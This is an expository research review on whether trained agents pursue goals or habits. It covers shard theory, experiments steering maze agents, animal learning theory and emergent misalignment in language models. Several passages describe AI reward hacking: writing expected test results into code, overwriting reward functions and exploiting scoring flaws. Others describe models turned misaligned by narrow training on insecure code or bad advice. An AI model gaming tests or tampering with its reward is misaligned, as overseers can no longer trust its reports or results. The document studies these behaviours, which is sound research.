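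The proof about ordinary training shows only that a wrong goal is possible, so it doesn't explain why a network learns to go to the corner when going to the cheese would earn the same reward. An agent that reaches the cheese wherever it is may not be pursuing it as a goal in the psychologists' sense. It could have learned to approach cheese on sight, in which case it would keep doing so after the cheese had lost its value.

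## Is a trained agent a bundle of context-triggered behaviours?

An agent could approach cheese whenever some is nearby and otherwise head for the corner, without having one goal that explains both. Shard theory is the hypothesis that training by reward generally produces agents like this. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two AI alignment researchers, proposed it in a 2022 essay about how people come to have values. A shard is a set of influences on an agent's decisions that was formed by similar past reinforcement and becomes active in situations like those in which it formed.

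### From a reflex to a plan

Pope and Turner make three assumptions about the brain. First, the cortex starts out largely random, so genes don't build in a liking for juice or a concern for friends. Second, the brain learns to predict its own sensory input, which builds a world model, a representation of what is around it and what is likely to happen next. Third, the brain learns by reinforcement. Genes do specify simple circuits, which respond to events such as the taste of sugar by strengthening whatever computations led up to those events.

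Critics object to the first assumption because many attitudes, including political ones, are partly heritable. Defenders reply that mathematical ability is heritable too, although evolution is unlikely to have built mathematics into the brain. Genes could make a difference just by changing how a brain region learns, so heritable differences are compatible with learned values. This doesn't show that the cortex starts out random. AI researchers don't have to settle the matter, because developers normally set a network's weights at random before training.

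In Pope and Turner's main example, a baby happens to get juice into its mouth. The sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens the computations that came before it, such as those for grabbing a pouch in front of the baby. At this stage, grabbing is a reflex that Hull could have described. Later, the baby's world model represents an unseen pouch behind the baby. If the baby happens to turn round, seeing the pouch triggers the grabbing, and the reward strengthens the turning as well. After many such episodes, the baby turns round because it represents the juice as behind it. It can then learn more general rules, such as making whatever movement it predicts will bring juice into view, which is a crude form of planning.

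By this time the baby has other shards, perhaps for playing with toys or being near adults, and it can't act on all of them at once. Pope and Turner describe shards as bidding for plans. When the juice shard is active, the baby is more likely to choose plans that its world model predicts will lead to juice. "Bidding" need only mean that several influences affect one choice, without any negotiation between them. A baby that kept turning back and forth between the juice and a friendly adult would reach neither, so reinforcement should favour sticking to one plan.

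*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, which assesses the theory piece by piece, gives a simpler version for neural networks, in which shards favour actions instead of plans. Each active shard adds to the scores of the actions it favours, and the network converts the total scores into probabilities. With two actions whose scores are s₁ and s₂, the probability of the first is:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂)))

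Suppose one path at a junction leads to cheese and the other to the corner. The corner shard adds 1 to the score of the corner path. When the cheese is near, the cheese shard adds 2 to the score of the cheese path, and the agent goes for the cheese with a probability of about 0.73. When the cheese is far away, the cheese shard adds only 0.5, and the probability falls to about 0.38. The agent's behaviour changes with the situation even though its weights stay the same.

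A shard at the reflex stage is a habit, but a mature shard isn't. The mature juice shard depends on predictions about which plans lead to juice, so it meets the psychologists' belief criterion. If someone moved the juice to another room, the baby would go there. Whether the shard meets the desire criterion is less clear. Past reinforcement formed the shard, and if juice later makes the baby ill, the theory doesn't require the shard to weaken before the baby tries juice again. The illness might instead strengthen a different shard that favours plans without juice. Shards therefore range from habits to flexible pursuit of a goal, so evidence that an agent has shards doesn't show that it has habits.

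Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, also expects reinforcement to produce some plain habits. The brain's reward circuits can't isolate the exact computations that led to a reward, so they might strengthen everything that was active in the previous 30 seconds, including irrelevant movements. Some of these movements would survive as tics triggered by particular situations, but they wouldn't grow into larger shards because they don't lead to reward reliably enough.

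### Does training by reward make an agent seek reward?

Shard theory predicts that agents will mostly care about things like juice, rather than the reward that juice triggers. Turner argued for this separately in 2022, mainly with policy gradient methods in mind. Suppose a developer trains a robot to tidy up by pressing a reward button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations the robot's network was using at the time, which are about rubbish, bins and how to grab. Later, the robot learns what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, training would make it more likely to press again, but that gives it no reason to press unless it already wants rewards. Shard theorists compare reward to a chisel, because it shapes what an agent cares about without having to be one of those things.

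Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it favours wanting reward no more than it favours other traits that go with getting reward. A robot that wants rubbish in bins scores as well as one that wants reward, just as going right scored as well as seeking the coin in CoinRun. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people mostly care about other things.

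People don't single-mindedly seek reward either. Udell points out that many people avoid heroin even though they know it would strongly activate their reward circuits. They predict that it would strengthen their desire for the drug at the expense of everything else they care about. Turner grants that some people value pleasure for its own sake, and he expects intelligent agents to have a weaker, secondary interest in reward.

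The reply about selection is less convincing for agents trained on many tasks. An agent might be rewarded for binning rubbish in one task and for writing a correct proof in another, but only reward, or something close to it such as pleasing whoever marks the work, accompanies success in all of them. Every task could therefore strengthen an interest in reward, while only one would strengthen an interest in binning rubbish. Turner acknowledged this possibility in 2022, but noted that a set of separate interests, one for each task, would lead to the same rewarded behaviour.

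In a later restatement of his argument, Turner separates two things that people call reward hacking. In specification gaming, an agent finds an unintended way to earn a high score, as when a model writes the expected test results into a program instead of making the program work. In reward optimization, an agent tries to increase the score for its own sake, for example by overwriting the code that calculates it. Turner's argument was about reward optimization. By 2025, language models were often finding ways to score well without doing what developers wanted, and some readers thought this refuted him, but he says that what people have observed is almost entirely specification gaming.

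If the software agent described earlier writes expected results into a program, it may want the tests to pass, it may want the reward, or it may have learned to do this whenever a test fails. Its written reasoning may not show which, because an agent that writes about getting a higher reward could be using the word loosely to mean doing well, or imitating what people have written about AI. Turner cites a 2024 Anthropic experiment in which researchers tried to lead a Claude model step by step towards changing its own reward function, and the model did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. He takes this as support for his view, but the experiment tested only one way of seeking reward, and developers have since trained much more capable models.

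Turner has also withdrawn one of his original arguments. He had argued that reward was unlikely to become an agent's main goal because an agent early in training has no concept of reward, and so no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. But a language model learns about reward from text before its reinforcement learning begins. If it sometimes considers what would score well, training can strengthen that way of thinking. It has also been trained on claims that clever AI systems seek reward, and may behave accordingly. Turner now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. He has proposed a test that makes agents choose between reward and completing a task.

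### The pull of cheese and corner in a small network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for separate influences inside one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. Turner proposed and supervised the project, so it was partly a test of his own theory. The network has 3.5 million weights, and its only input is the current image of the maze. It was trained on 100,000 mazes in which the cheese was always somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 block of squares, and reaching it earned a reward of 10.

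The researchers ran the agent in 10,000 new mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside that block and the paths to the cheese and the corner split at some junction. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of these. A formula using three distances correctly predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese in 82% of mazes, while always guessing that it would was correct in 71%. The distances were the straight line from the cheese to the corner, the straight line from the cheese to the junction, and the number of steps from the cheese to the junction.

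The straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. An agent that weighed the effort of fetching the cheese should respond only to the number of steps, since it can't go through walls. So seeing cheese nearby seems to trigger the agent's approach, much as a context triggers a habit.

The network processes a picture by computing successive layers of numbers called activations. One layer about halfway through consists of 128 grids of 16 × 16 activations. Mini and colleagues looked through these grids and found 11 with high values where the cheese was. They tested whether the network used these 11 grids by replacing their activations with ones from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the junction changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it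 was in the same place.

They then raised a single activation in one of the 11 grids to mimic cheese at the matching place in the maze. The agent often went there and ignored the real cheese, though it was hard to steer to some places. Raising an activation in all 11 grids worked slightly better. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's location.

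In another experiment, the researchers recorded the layer's activations in a maze with cheese and again without it. Subtracting the difference between the two recordings from the layer's activations as the agent ran made it much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding the difference had no effect. For the corner, they compared a maze with a version that extended further up at the top right. Adding this difference drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. The researchers could also weaken the pull of the cheese and strengthen the pull of the corner at the same time, which suggests that the two tendencies are at least partly separate.

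After an edit to its activations, the agent finds its way to a new place, so it isn't approaching the cheese by a fixed series of moves. But none of the edits devalues the cheese. Subtracting the difference that the cheese makes to the activations often has the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, which is like hiding a rat's food instead of spoiling it. The results would be the same whether the agent wants cheese or automatically approaches any place that those activations mark.

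Switching between two destinations doesn't rule out a single set of preferences either. Someone who always prefers a good bakery to an average one, but dislikes walking, will go to the average one when it is close enough. The effect of straight-line distance counts against this explanation for the maze agent, but a formula that improves on guessing by 11 percentage points leaves a good deal unexplained.

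The study is weak evidence about large models. Its network learned one game, in which going to the cheese and going to the corner nearly always required the same moves, so the network seldom had to choose between them during training. The researchers could also find the relevant activations by eye because the grids preserve the layout of the maze. They couldn't find a language model's goal of satisfying a user this way, if it has one, because that goal doesn't correspond to a location.

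Later evidence hasn't settled how many influences guide an agent. Brown and Young found that their maze agents made consistent choices, but this fits a single scale of preferences as well as it fits several shards. For language models, there is informed opinion but little direct testing. In a 2026 discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one contributor thinks the theory describes current models fairly well, because they neither maximize one thing nor aim at reward.

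### What does shard theory add?

Some critics say that shard theory mostly gives new names to old ideas. Sceptics about deep learning have long described neural networks as collections of rules of thumb, and decades ago Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind* described intelligence as built from simple parts. In a discussion of *An ML Interpretation of Shard Theory*, one reader said that people seemed to be reinventing behaviourism, this time by programming agents for which it is true. A defender replied that behaviourism is wrong and importantly different from shard theory. The reader has a point about shards at the reflex stage, but the defender has a point about mature shards, which work through a representation of their object that Hull's stimulus-response connections lack.

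Critics also complain that the theory doesn't explain how simple rules, such as grabbing visible juice, become shards that plan and negotiate like small agents. If each shard is like an agent, the question of how a collection of rules turns into an agent arises again for each shard. Turner has agreed that this is a substantial gap.

Shard theory also doesn't provide a way to calculate how strong a shard will be or how a network combines competing bids. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* reports that it is hard to extract predictions about policy gradient agents that are both testable and not obvious. The definition of a shard includes only computations that helped to bring reward, so it excludes useless actions that training can strengthen because they happened to come shortly before a reward.

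Defenders answer that shard theory does rule things out. In obedience experiments, people followed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. Shard theory attributes this to earlier rewards for deference in similar situations, and it would count against the theory if people became especially deferential around chihuahuas. But any theory in which learning carries over to similar situations makes the same prediction. A more demanding test would be to predict from an agent's training how often it will choose cheese over the corner at each distance. Mini and colleagues instead fitted their formula to what the agent did.

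Agents that search through possible futures aren't well described as bundles of context-triggered behaviours. MuZero, a game-playing program, learns to predict the value of positions and searches for moves that lead to high predicted values, so it seems to pursue the output of an internal evaluation. A commenter on *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* replies that such a program uses its evaluation as a tool, and that its computations are mostly about things like putting pressure on the opponent's queen. This may be right about what the program cares about, if it cares about anything, but the program still chooses moves by comparing their predicted results. Another critic has offered to bet that Dreamer, a training method in which the agent learns a model of its surroundings, would produce agents that find the cheese in new mazes more often. If so, the maze agent's tendency to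 head for the corner may come more from how it was trained than from training by reward in general.

Even if training first produces a bundle of shards, one may come to dominate. A shard that plans can steer the agent away from situations that would strengthen other shards. In the earlier calculation, if reinforcement raises the cheese shard's contribution from 2 to 4 while the corner shard's stays at 1, the probability of going for the cheese rises from 0.73 to 0.95. An agent that plans well for a few outcomes might also unlearn its older rules of thumb because they interfere with its plans.

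Shard theorists accept much of this. Udell expects large shards to negotiate, and thinks an agent whose shards negotiated perfectly would act roughly as if it were maximizing one combined measure of value. Turner has described a possible late stage of training in which an AI system reflects on its conflicting shards and settles on a single set of preferences. The contributor to the 2026 discussion who thinks the theory fits current language models expects more intelligent and reflective ones to become maximizers or start to aim at reward by default. On all three accounts, the bundle could be a stage that agents pass through, though none of the three has evidence of this happening in a real system.

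### Training history or simplicity?

How long such a stage lasts depends partly on how training selects among policies that would earn the same reward. One view is that training tends towards the simplest of these policies, whatever happened earlier in training. A single goal that works everywhere may be simpler than many separate rules, so the goal should eventually replace the rules if training is long and varied. Shard theorists instead think that what an agent learns first strongly affects what it learns later.

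Early learning could persist under the policy gradient rule because the rule's factor of 1 − p shrinks as the rewarded action's probability, p, rises. If a tendency to head for the corner raises p from 0.5 to 0.99 in most training mazes, the factor falls from 0.5 to 0.01. A reward then strengthens any other tendency that would lead to the same move, such as approaching cheese, only a fiftieth as much. Heading for the corner could therefore persist even if it isn't the simpler rule, as long as the agent learns it first and it keeps working. Much longer training could still gradually remove it, particularly if the developer penalizes unnecessary complexity.

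The evidence is mixed. One critic of shard theory trained four small networks on the same arithmetic problems, changing only their random starting weights, and the networks learned different internal solutions. But networks can calculate the same answers in different ways without differing in anything like a goal. Mini and colleagues found that distance had mostly similar effects in more than a dozen networks trained with different cheese regions, which suggests that the influence of the cheese and the corner isn't peculiar to one training run.

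Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed in 2025 that changing the training levels can change which goal an agent pursues, but both views predict this, since the levels affect what earns reward as well as what the agent learns first. To test which view is right, a developer could train agents on the same mazes in different orders, with some seeing cheese away from the corner at the start of training and others only near the end. If the late group kept heading for the corner after long further training on the full mixture of mazes, the training order would be the most likely reason. If both groups ended up pursuing the cheese equally often, the order would matter much less than shard theory suggests.

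## How do trained behaviours carry over to new situations?

Shard theory gives no measure of how closely a new situation must resemble earlier ones to activate a shard. Psychologists have measured how similarity affects animals' responses since the 1950s. They train an animal with one stimulus, such as a coloured light, then test it with others that differ by known amounts. The resulting curve, called a generalization gradient, shows how the animal's response weakens as the stimulus becomes less like the trained one.

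In 1956 Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish published one of the first such gradients for pigeons. They gave the birds food for pecking at a disc lit at 550 nanometres (nm), a yellowish green. They then showed other colours in random order and gave no more food. The pigeons pecked most at 550 nm, and Guttman (1958) describes their pecking in *Experiments in Discrimination* as declining in proportion to the difference in wavelength.

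The food had come on an interval schedule, which makes animals slow to give up when the food stops, so the experimenters could test many colours. The test may still have affected the result a little. *Attention & Categorization*, a University of Louisiana teaching page, notes that an animal may learn during testing that the new stimuli don't lead to the outcome.

An early review of this research, whose abstract appears in Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals*, found no link between how steep the gradient is in a part of the spectrum and how easily pigeons see colour differences there. If the pigeons had responded as they did because they couldn't tell some of the colours apart, the gradient should have been steeper where they see differences more easily.

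A generalisation gradient doesn't show whether the pecking is a habit. If it is, the pigeon pecks less at a 570 nm light than at the training colour because the 570 nm light is a weaker trigger. But a pigeon that pecks to get food would also peck less at 570 nm, because it is less sure that pecking this colour will produce food.

### Peak shift

A few years later, Hanson gave pigeons food for pecking at light of 550 nm but none for pecking at 560 nm. When he tested them with other colours, they pecked much more at 540 nm than at 550 nm, although pecking at 540 nm had never brought them food. Their pecking fell sharply at 530 nm and below. Psychologists call this result peak shift, and *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension* (Livesey and McLaren, 2009) describes it.

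Kenneth Spence, Hull's student, had offered an explanation in 1937. Reward builds a tendency to respond, called excitation, which spreads to similar stimuli. Responding without reward builds inhibition, which spreads in the same way. The animal's response to any stimulus depends on the excitation minus the inhibition.

Suppose excitation has a height of 1 at 550 nm, and inhibition has a height of 0.5 around an unrewarded light at 570 nm. If both have the same bell shape, the net tendency to respond at wavelength x is:

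exp(−(x − 550)²/450) − 0.5 × exp(−(x − 570)²/450)

| Wavelength (nm) | Excitation | Inhibition | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 540 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| 546.5 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| 550 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 560 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 570 | 0.41 | 0.50 | −0.09 |

The net tendency is highest near 546.5 nm. The excitation curve is almost flat around 550 nm, so a small shift away from the unrewarded light at 570 nm reduces inhibition more than it reduces excitation. If the unrewarded light were at 560 nm instead, the peak would move further, to about 545.2 nm.

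Spence's theory predicted the shift before anyone had observed it, but according to the early review it didn't predict the exact curve that Hanson found. Five later experiments in *The nature of discrimination learning in pigeons* (2008) supported a modified version of Spence's proposals.

The pigeons pecked less at 530 nm than at 540 nm, even though 530 nm is greener, so they probably hadn't learned a rule such as "peck at the greener light". People often do follow such rules. In most experiments where people sort simple stimuli into two categories, they become more accurate towards the extremes, even far beyond the stimuli they trained on.

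Livesey and McLaren tried to make a rule hard to find. They taught 32 people to press one key for a shade of green and another key for a very similar shade, with an unrelated task in between so that nobody could compare the two. They then tested 15 colours from greenish yellow to greenish blue. At first, people were most accurate on colours slightly beyond the two they had trained on, as in peak shift. Later in the test, they were more accurate the more extreme the colour was. In a second experiment, the early peak shift was related to being unable to describe the difference between the trained colours. Livesey and McLaren conclude that people began by responding to similarity and switched to a rule once the wider range of colours revealed one.

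### Shepard's law

Equal steps in wavelength may not look equally different to a pigeon. Roger Shepard's 1987 article *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science* replaces physical scales with distances in a psychological space. He worked out these distances from the animals' or people's own responses, by placing stimuli so that a single curve related distance to generalization for every pair. For many kinds of stimuli, this curve was close to an exponential:

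g = e^(−d/k)

Here g is the strength of the response to a new stimulus relative to the response to the trained one, d is the distance between the two stimuli, and k sets how far the response spreads. Each equal increase in d reduces g by the same fraction.

Shepard also explained why the curve should have this shape. An animal that finds one berry edible can assume that edible berries occupy some region of the space around that berry, but it doesn't know how big the region is. Suppose the region is a stretch of a line 10, 20 or 40 units long, each equally likely, and the known berry could be anywhere in it. Another berry 10 units away then has a 0.42 probability of being in the region, and one 20 units away has a 0.17 probability. The probability falls by 0.58 over the first 10 units and by only 0.25 over the next 10, so the curve is steep at first and then flattens.

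Spence's subtraction produces a peak shift only if the top of the gradient is rounded, as in the worked example, or if the two gradients fall at different enough rates. If both gradients were exponential with the same k, a step below 550 nm would reduce excitation and inhibition by the same fraction, and the net peak would stay at 550 nm. Confusion between nearby stimuli could round the top of the gradient.

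### How one cue blocks another

Most stimuli have several features, and training has to connect the response to some of them. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how an animal learns about several cues that appear together. After each trial, the strength V of each cue that was present changes by:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

λ is the total strength that the outcome can support, and ΣV is the current total strength of all the cues present. The learning rate is the product of α, which is larger for more noticeable cues, and β, which depends on the outcome. This rule resembles the earlier one for stored values, except that the prediction error depends on the combined prediction of all the cues.

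Suppose λ is 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and a tone comes before food 50 times. The tone's strength reaches 0.995. The experimenter then adds a light and presents both before food 50 more times. The tone already predicts the food almost perfectly, so little error is left to learn from, and the light's strength ends below 0.003. If the tone and the light had both been new, each would have reached about 0.5.

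Psychologists call it blocking when earlier training on one of two cues that vary together reduces learning about the other. Vom Saal (1967) gives this definition in *Blocking the Acquisition of Stimulus Control in Operant Discrimination Learning*, a study of pigeons.

### What maze agents prefer after training

Brown and Young found a similar effect in artificial agents. They trained agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated 8 × 8 mazes. Reaching the object earned a reward of 1, and every other move incurred a penalty of 0.1. All the agents trained on one goal for 3 million steps, and some then trained on a second goal for another 3 million. Of the 298 agents, 108 trained with only the goal object in the maze. The rest also trained with a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward.

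The researchers then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had a colour or shape that had never been a goal. Each agent ran through 100 mazes for every pair.

The object scores mentioned earlier came from these tests. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs, and the scores correctly predicted 89.73% of its choices on the rest, excluding near ties. This is good evidence of coherence, but the scores predict an agent's choices from its other choices, without using its training history.

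The agents trained without distractors showed three patterns:

- **Some features carried over more than others.** Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, the colour of the maze walls, mattered least.
- **Early preferences persisted.** An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature had earned anything in the second stage.
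- **Old features held back new ones.** An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red even more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

The third pattern looks like blocking. Red already led the agent to the new goal, so the cross shape could add little.

### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training alone. In the model, an object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and the agent goes to a lone object with probability 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Training on a goal raises the values of its features until v reaches a limit, which was about 1.43 in the fitted model. Each feature's value rises in proportion to a fitted strength, which was roughly 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 8.9 for cross.

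The following values come from a simplified version that starts every feature at zero and ignores how training one feature changes the value of another.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond only | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.95 |

After training on the red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 0.81, so the second stage adds only 0.62, split between red and cross. The second stage doesn't change the diamond's value. Reversing the order of the stages more than doubles the final value of the cross. Brown and Young found a similar order effect in the real agents when the two goals shared a feature, but no strong effect when they didn't.

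Brown and Young's model clearly draws on Rescorla and Wagner's. In both, learning depends on how far the combined value of the features present falls short of a limit, and most of the gain goes to the more noticeable features. But Brown and Young derived their update from a policy gradient, so it changes how likely the agent is to pursue an object rather than how strongly it expects an outcome.

Ignoring runs in which the agent reached neither object, the full model correctly predicted the preferred object in 79.03% of pairs that weren't near ties. The researchers fitted the model's 57 settings to the same data, but its predictions were almost as good for training sequences that they held out. A version that ignored the order of the two training stages was nearly as accurate, at 78.58%, while one that used only the last stage reached 71.69%. So an agent's earlier training mattered a good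 deal, but the order of the stages usually mattered much less. These results support the importance of training order less strongly than the examples with shared features do.

All the agents had the same type of network, which is known to favour shape over colour. The researchers trained only one agent on each sequence and studied only features they had built into the objects. Even so, the model's accuracy fell to 75.26% when it left out how training on one feature affected the value of others.

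Testing for peak shift would be a natural next step. Livesey and McLaren note that learning rules based on prediction error can closely match the gradients that animals show after discrimination training, so trained networks might well show peak shift too. But there seems to be no published direct test in a modern reinforcement learning agent or a language model. Brown and Young's experiment with distractors comes fairly close, because the agents had to choose one object over another, but crosses and rings aren't steps along a scale, so a shifted peak couldn't appear in the results.

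A better test would reward an agent for approaching one shade of green, penalise it for approaching a slightly yellower one, and then offer a wide range of shades. If the agent preferred a slightly bluer green but ignored blue, it would probably be responding to similarity. If its preference kept rising all the way to blue, it would more likely have learned something like a rule.

### Measuring similarity in a language model

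A generalization gradient is hard to draw for a language model because texts have no equivalent of wavelength. Two requests can mean opposite things though they share most of their words, or mean the same thing though they share none. People also respond to learned relations between stimuli that have nothing physical in common, as *Mediated Generalization and Stimulus Equivalence* describes, and language consists largely of such relations.

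Training changes the distance between the activations that two texts produce inside the network, which complicates the obvious solution of measuring that distance. *Categorical Perception* (2020) describes a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits and tested on a series of images that gradually changed from a 4 to a 9. Before training, neighbouring images were about equally far apart in the network. After training, the distance between neighbours peaked at the boundary between the two digits.

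If researchers measure the distance between situations only after training, they could explain the agent's behaviour with a similarity that the training itself created. A fairer test is to measure the distances before that training and use them to predict where the new behaviour will appear.

### Emergent misalignment

The hardest case for this approach is emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in a much wider range of situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about unrelated topics. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that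 the researchers had fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the wider misalignment mostly disappeared.

A question about dictators has little in common with a piece of insecure code, so the behaviour seems to have carried over to a situation far from training on any generalisation gradient. The network may represent the two as more similar than they look. Alternatively, training may have strengthened a general persona that the model can adopt in any situation.

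In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested the first explanation using 822 user requests that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each request's activations were from the average for the training examples. They then trained the models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and had another AI model score how evil the models' answers were.

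After the harmful training, models tended to give more evil answers to requests that were closer to the training examples. The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The correlation was only −0.07 for models without the harmful training, so the pattern wasn't just due to the close requests drawing bad answers from any model.

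This is the closest match to a pigeon's gradient in language models, but −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts a single answer. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 requests at a time, which removes much of the variation, and reported the best result from any layer of each network. For the three kinds of advice, the closer requests also tended to be more open-ended, which may leave more room for a harmful answer, but open-endedness doesn't explain the result for insecure code.

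The format of the training examples mattered too. When Li and colleagues compared the same content written as advice and as code, training on the code version produced about half as much misalignment on average. This makes sense if the behaviour spreads to similar requests, because the test questions look more like requests for advice than requests for code.

Two other studies support the same conclusion. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations before narrow training could predict how aligned its answers to different questions would be afterwards. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that training and test questions produced similar activations before training, and that training shifted those activations in similar directions.

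The evidence for a persona comes from interventions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a small set of directions in the original model's activations that four unrelated kinds of harmful training share. Removing these directions throughout training reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without harmful training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three of the five components most involved in misalignment were the same in all three of its models.

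Li and colleagues dispute the persona account. They found that models trained on medical and financial advice had similar misalignment directions, but that the insecure-code direction was almost unrelated to the medical one. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made the model more misaligned. When they prompted a model to act evil instead of training it to, how evil it acted didn't depend on distance from the training examples.

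The two explanations may be compatible. Training could strengthen a persona, and how strongly a request brings it out could depend on how similar the request is to the training examples. That would fit Brown and Young's agents, in which a value for red affected the response to any red object, but the object's other features also affected it. It would also explain the security-course result, if the feature that carried over was harmful intent and the new framing removed it. But it doesn't explain why the misalignment directions differed so much between code and advice, so more than one feature may carry over.

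Some of the findings may also depend on how researchers measure misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial properties of the training examples. Earlier researchers had reported that a little good training quickly reverses the misalignment, but most of this apparent recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment can be misaligned in entirely different ways, so equal rates don't show that the same behaviour has spread.

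None of these results shows whether the misaligned behaviour is a habit. In most of the experiments, the model learned by copying examples and then answered single questions, so its answers had no outcome to devalue. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, during which a model exploited flaws in its scoring. An agent like that would be easier to test, because a researcher could make the exploit worthless and see whether the agent kept using it.

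## Do brains and trained networks separate habits from goals?

A rat that keeps pressing a lever for spoiled pellets may have forgotten what the lever produces, or it may remember but press anyway. Either way, it would behave the same in a devaluation test, so neuroscientists have damaged or silenced small parts of the brain to see how the test result changes.

Much of this work concerns the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain that receives signals from the cortex and helps select actions. The part nearer the side of the head is called the dorsolateral striatum, and the part nearer the middle is called the dorsomedial striatum.

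### Damage to two parts of the striatum

In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) trained rats to press a lever for sugar on interval schedules, which tend to produce habits. Some rats had damage to the dorsolateral striatum, and the others had the same surgery without the damage. Injections that cause nausea then gave some rats in each group a distaste for sugar. Those rats reduced their sugar intake by similar amounts in both groups, but in the extinction test, only the ones with dorsolateral damage pressed less because of their distaste.

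A second experiment added rats with damage to the dorsomedial striatum. These rats kept pressing for the devalued sugar, so damage to just any part of the striatum doesn't produce the result. Watson and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment by Yin's group in which dorsomedial damage had the opposite effect. Those rats responded habitually when they would normally have been goal-directed, whether the damage came before or after training.

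Researchers call this pattern a double dissociation. Dorsolateral damage makes rats more sensitive to the value of the sugar than healthy rats are, which wouldn't happen if any brain damage impaired goal-directed control first because it is harder than habit. The dorsomedial result alone wouldn't rule out that explanation.

Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, found similar effects in mice that pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. Some mice had two days of training on the final interval schedule and others had seven. Each mouse was tested twice, once after drinking each flavour. The mice with two days of training pressed much less after drinking the flavour they had worked for, while those with seven days pressed about equally in both tests.

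The same mice then had an omission test, in which a drink arrived every 20 seconds but each lever press restarted the clock, so a mouse that pressed every 15 seconds would get nothing. The mice with longer training pressed more and received fewer drinks. When Manusky and colleagues inhibited the dorsolateral striatum in mice with longer training, the mice became sensitive again in both kinds of test.

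### Two areas of the prefrontal cortex

Watson and colleagues also cite a 2003 experiment on two neighbouring areas at the front of the rat's brain, the prelimbic and infralimbic cortex. Each rat learned to press one lever for food pellets in one chamber and a different lever for sugar solution in another. By the end of training, the rat had earned about 500 rewards in one chamber and 50 in the other. It then ate its fill of one reward before an extinction test in both chambers.

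Healthy rats pressed less for the reward they had just eaten in the chamber where they had little training, but not in the one where they had a lot. Rats with prelimbic damage did not press less in either chamber, while rats with infralimbic damage pressed less in both. All three groups had learned to press equally fast, so their training performance did not reveal this difference. The groups were small, with only seven rats left in the infralimbic group after the researchers excluded those with misplaced damage.

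### How a habit can hide knowledge of the outcome

If silencing the habit after long training makes a rat press less for spoiled sugar than for good sugar, the habit must have been suppressing the rat's knowledge that pressing produces sugar without erasing it. Had training erased that knowledge and left only a stimulus-response connection, the rat might press less overall, but the value of the sugar should make no difference. The rat can't have learned what pressing produces during the extinction test, because no sugar arrives.

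This argument works only if the habit forms before the researchers suppress it. Yin and colleagues' rats had brain damage throughout training, so they may never have formed a habit. Stronger evidence comes from optogenetics, in which researchers modify neurons so that light can switch them off for a few seconds at a time.

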